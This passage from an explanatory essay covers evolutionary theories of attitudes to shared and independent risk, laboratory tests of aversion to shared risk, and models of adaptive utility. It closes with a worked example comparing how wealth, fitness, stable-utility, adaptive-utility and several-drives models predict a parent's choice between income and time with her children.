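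Their result for birth and death rates depends on those rates being the same at every age. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, let the rates vary with age. If everyone reproduced at the same age, the continuous model would behave like Robson's original. Humans are somewhere between these two cases, since they cannot have children until more than a decade after birth.

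Shared risk can speed up population growth, however, once age is taken into account. Robson and Samuelson (2019) give conditions under which shared variation in fertility speeds up growth when it affects the young and slows it when it affects the old. Shared variation in death rates speeds up growth whether it affects the young or the old. Robson and Robalino say that selection usually, but not always, favours independent risk. To predict from the theory which attitude to risk people inherited, we would therefore need to know much about how their ancestors lived and died.

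### Testing people's attitudes to shared risk

Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino looked for the attitude in 2024 laboratory experiments, which Robson and Robalino describe. Each participant chose how many boxes to stack, from none to 50, and a laser then fired at a random height. The participant earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack, and nothing if it hit. Someone who cared only about the average payment would stack 25 boxes. Participants who did the task alone stacked 19.5 on average.

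Each participant also did one of three tasks that involved 30 other people:

- In the first, her choice set the height of everyone's stack, and one laser decided all the payments.
- In the second, she chose only for herself and could see the others' stacks, but the same laser threatened them all.
- The third was like the second, except that her stack hung from the ceiling, so she tended to win when the others lost.

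Her own chances for any number of boxes were the same in every task. If she cared only about her own payment, she should have stacked the same number each time.

Participants took less risk in the first two tasks than when they were alone. They might have been cautious in the first because they were choosing for other people, but that does not explain their caution in the second. Imitation might explain it, since they could see what others had chosen. But they could also see this in the third task, where they took slightly more risk than when alone, although the difference was not statistically significant.

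The results support an aversion to shared risk, but the effect looks small. Robson and Robalino describe participants' attitudes with a utility function that raises money to a power, which averaged 0.738 when people were alone and fell by 0.0118 in the first group task. They compare this drop with the difference between men and women, but it would lower the best stack for someone with the average power by only about a fifth of a box.

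A dislike of shared risk might also have been learned. A farmer whose crop fails can borrow from neighbours whose crops did well, but not if everyone's crop has failed. People who had noticed this might avoid shared risk out of habit, even in a laboratory. Experiments with gambles can also mislead because participants may be responding to complexity rather than risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, found that people make many of the same odd choices when the payments are certain but described in as complicated a way as lotteries. This is less of a problem for comparisons between versions of the same task, although the versions with 30 other stacks gave participants more to think about.

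Robson and Orr (2021) apply the theory to the stock market. People invest much less in shares than their caution in other situations would suggest, a pattern economists call the equity premium puzzle. A crash hurts many investors at once, so a special aversion to shared risk could partly explain the puzzle.

### Choices that look irrational

The biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer asked in 2007 whether we should expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour. Okasha reports that they made an argument similar to Robson's. An observer who knows only one animal's chances may call its choice a mistake because he doesn't know how the rest of the population will fare.

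Inherited rules of choice, like inherited tastes, can lead to poor choices in new conditions. A bird in a laboratory may keep visiting the worse of two feeders, which wastes time if the feeders never change. In a wood where food runs out in one place and appears in another, the same habit would help it find the best place.

Okasha mentions experiments in which rats violated the Independence axiom in roughly the way people do, and he suggests that the violations have a common evolutionary origin. A common origin would not show that the violations ever helped rats or people to reproduce, since both might have inherited a brain that processes probabilities imperfectly. Okasha leaves open whether selection can explain the particular violations that economists have found.

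### Utility that shifts with circumstances

Even when risks are independent, selection can favour changes in how an animal values things because its brain is limited. Robson and Robalino describe a model in which the brain sorts outcomes into a few levels and cannot distinguish outcomes on the same level.

Suppose a forager sorts berry patches into four levels, and each patch is equally likely to hold any amount between 0 and 10 kilos. When choosing between two patches, she makes the fewest mistakes if the boundaries between levels are at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 kilos. The two patches then fall on the same level a quarter of the time, and she picks the worse one in half of those cases, so she chooses wrongly 12.5% of the time. In a richer season, the patches hold between 10 and 20 kilos. With the old boundaries, they would all be on the top level, and she would choose wrongly half the time. If the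 boundaries move to 12.5, 15 and 17.5 kilos, her error rate returns to 12.5%.

A patch with 12 kilos would have been on her top level before the boundaries moved, but is on her bottom level afterwards. She values the same berries differently because of what she has recently found. The boundaries can move without her calculating the odds. Whenever an outcome falls between two boundaries, both move slightly towards it, so more boundaries end up where outcomes are common. Robson and Robalino report a proof that, if the steps are small, this rule brings the boundaries close to the best positions.

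If a higher level also feels better, the model would explain why people's satisfaction rises when their lives improve and later returns to about where it was. It also predicts that people will like steadily rising incomes, because the boundaries lag behind and each year's pay seems good. In 1993 Robert Frank and Robert Hutchens pointed out that the pay of airline pilots and intercity bus drivers rises with years of service, though neither employer training nor improving skill seems to explain it. A taste for rising pay is one possible reason.

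The forager could satisfy all the axioms within each season, but no fixed utility function of kilos describes her choices in both. An economist could restore a fixed function by treating "12 kilos after a poor season" and "12 kilos after a rich season" as different outcomes, but would then need a theory of how her past affects her choices in order to predict them.

### Why people overestimate later satisfaction

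Robson and Samuelson (2011) apply the same idea to successive choices. They assume that utility has upper and lower limits, because the brain can respond only so strongly, and that people cannot reliably distinguish very similar utilities.

Suppose a hunter first chooses between a rich valley and a poor one, and then decides each day where to hunt within it. When she compares the valleys, the rich one has a utility of 0.8 and the poor one 0.2. Once she settles in either valley, her scale adjusts so that an ordinary day there is worth 0.5, which leaves room above and below to distinguish good days from bad ones. She therefore overestimated how satisfied she would be in the rich valley and how dissatisfied she would be in the poor one.

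Selection would not necessarily correct this error. Robson and Samuelson show that people who correctly anticipated their later utility could make choices that were worse for reproduction. If the hunter foresaw that an ordinary day would be worth 0.5 in either place, she would have no reason to walk to the rich valley. Her mistaken forecast gives her a reason to go, and the adjustment in her utility then makes her later choices more accurate.

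The model depends on people not learning about the adjustment, which is more plausible for a move someone makes once in her life than for one she makes every year. It also does not follow that she should trust her forecast, because the forecast serves reproduction and she may care more about being satisfied. Sunstein (2022), in *On the limited policy relevance of evolutionary explanations*, warns that even a good evolutionary explanation of a choice does not show that it is rational or good for the person. Overconfidence, for example, may have evolutionary foundations and still lead people into terrible mistakes.

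### A parent's choice between income and time

The models make different predictions about ordinary decisions. Suppose a mother of two can work long hours, earn $80,000 a year and have 10 hours a week with her children, or work short hours, earn $50,000 and have 25. The figures are invented.

If a worker maximises wealth, she will work long hours and accept any overtime that pays. But she values money mainly for what it can buy, and she may prefer an afternoon with her children to anything the extra pay would buy. Wealth is a reasonable substitute for utility only when her options differ in nothing else she cares about, as when she chooses between two savings accounts with the same risk.

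If she maximises fitness, she will choose whichever job leads to more descendants. In a country where nearly all children survive, more money or time for her two children is unlikely to change that number much, so she would take the job that makes it easiest to have a third child and a fourth. Few parents seem to choose jobs this way, and the Swedish families described earlier did not convert their advantages into more descendants. A modeller would also have to know how the choice affects later generations and whether the risks are shared.

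A stable utility function can include both income and time. Suppose her utility is the square root of her income in thousands of dollars plus 1.2 times the square root of her weekly hours with the children. Long hours are worth 8.94 + 3.79 = 12.73, and short hours 7.07 + 6.00 = 13.07, so she chooses short hours. She would switch if the long-hours job paid more than about $86,000. An economist could estimate the weight of 1.2 from her earlier choices and test it on new offers.

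With adaptive utility, the salary at which she switches depends on what she is used to. If she has earned $90,000 for years, $50,000 will seem very low and she may choose long hours. After living on $50,000 for a while, she might turn down the $86,000 that would once have tempted her. Debts could also produce part of this difference, since people with high incomes often have large mortgages. A fair test would therefore compare parents with similar financial commitments.

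She may also have several drives that respond to different events. Concern for her daughter might lead her to refuse $400 to work on a Saturday when the girl has a fever, and worry about money might lead her to accept $150 on a later Saturday when the rent is due. No fixed exchange rate between money and hours fits both choices.

| What she maximises or follows | Prediction | Evidence against it |
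|---|---|---|
| Wealth | She takes the higher pay | She gives up pay for time |
| Fitness | She takes the job that allows more children | She could afford more children but wants two |
| A stable utility function | She switches at about $86,000, whatever she earned before | The switching point moves with her recent income |
| Adaptive utility | The switching point moves with what she is used to | It stays put after her income changes |
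| Several drives | Fevers and bills change how she trades money for time | The exchange rate is the same every week |

Here too, an economist could keep the utility function stable by counting a Saturday with a sick child as a different outcome from a Saturday with a healthy one. But a theory of her drives might predict in advance that fevers and bills affect her choices.

A single stable utility function is most useful when a person's circumstances are steady and the new choices resemble those used to estimate it. It might predict quite well how many parents at a firm would work two more hours a week for a 5% pay rise. A model with several drives is likely to describe a person better when hunger, fear or illness comes and goes.

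Accounting for shared risk would require a further change to the model. Suppose two employers offer a worker the same hours and pay, and she has a one-in-ten chance of losing either job. One employer lays people off individually, while the other would close the plant where most of her neighbours work. If her income after losing either job would be the same, a utility function of her own income and time ranks the two offers equally. If she has the aversion to shared risk that Robson's theory predicts, she will choose the employer that lays people off individually.
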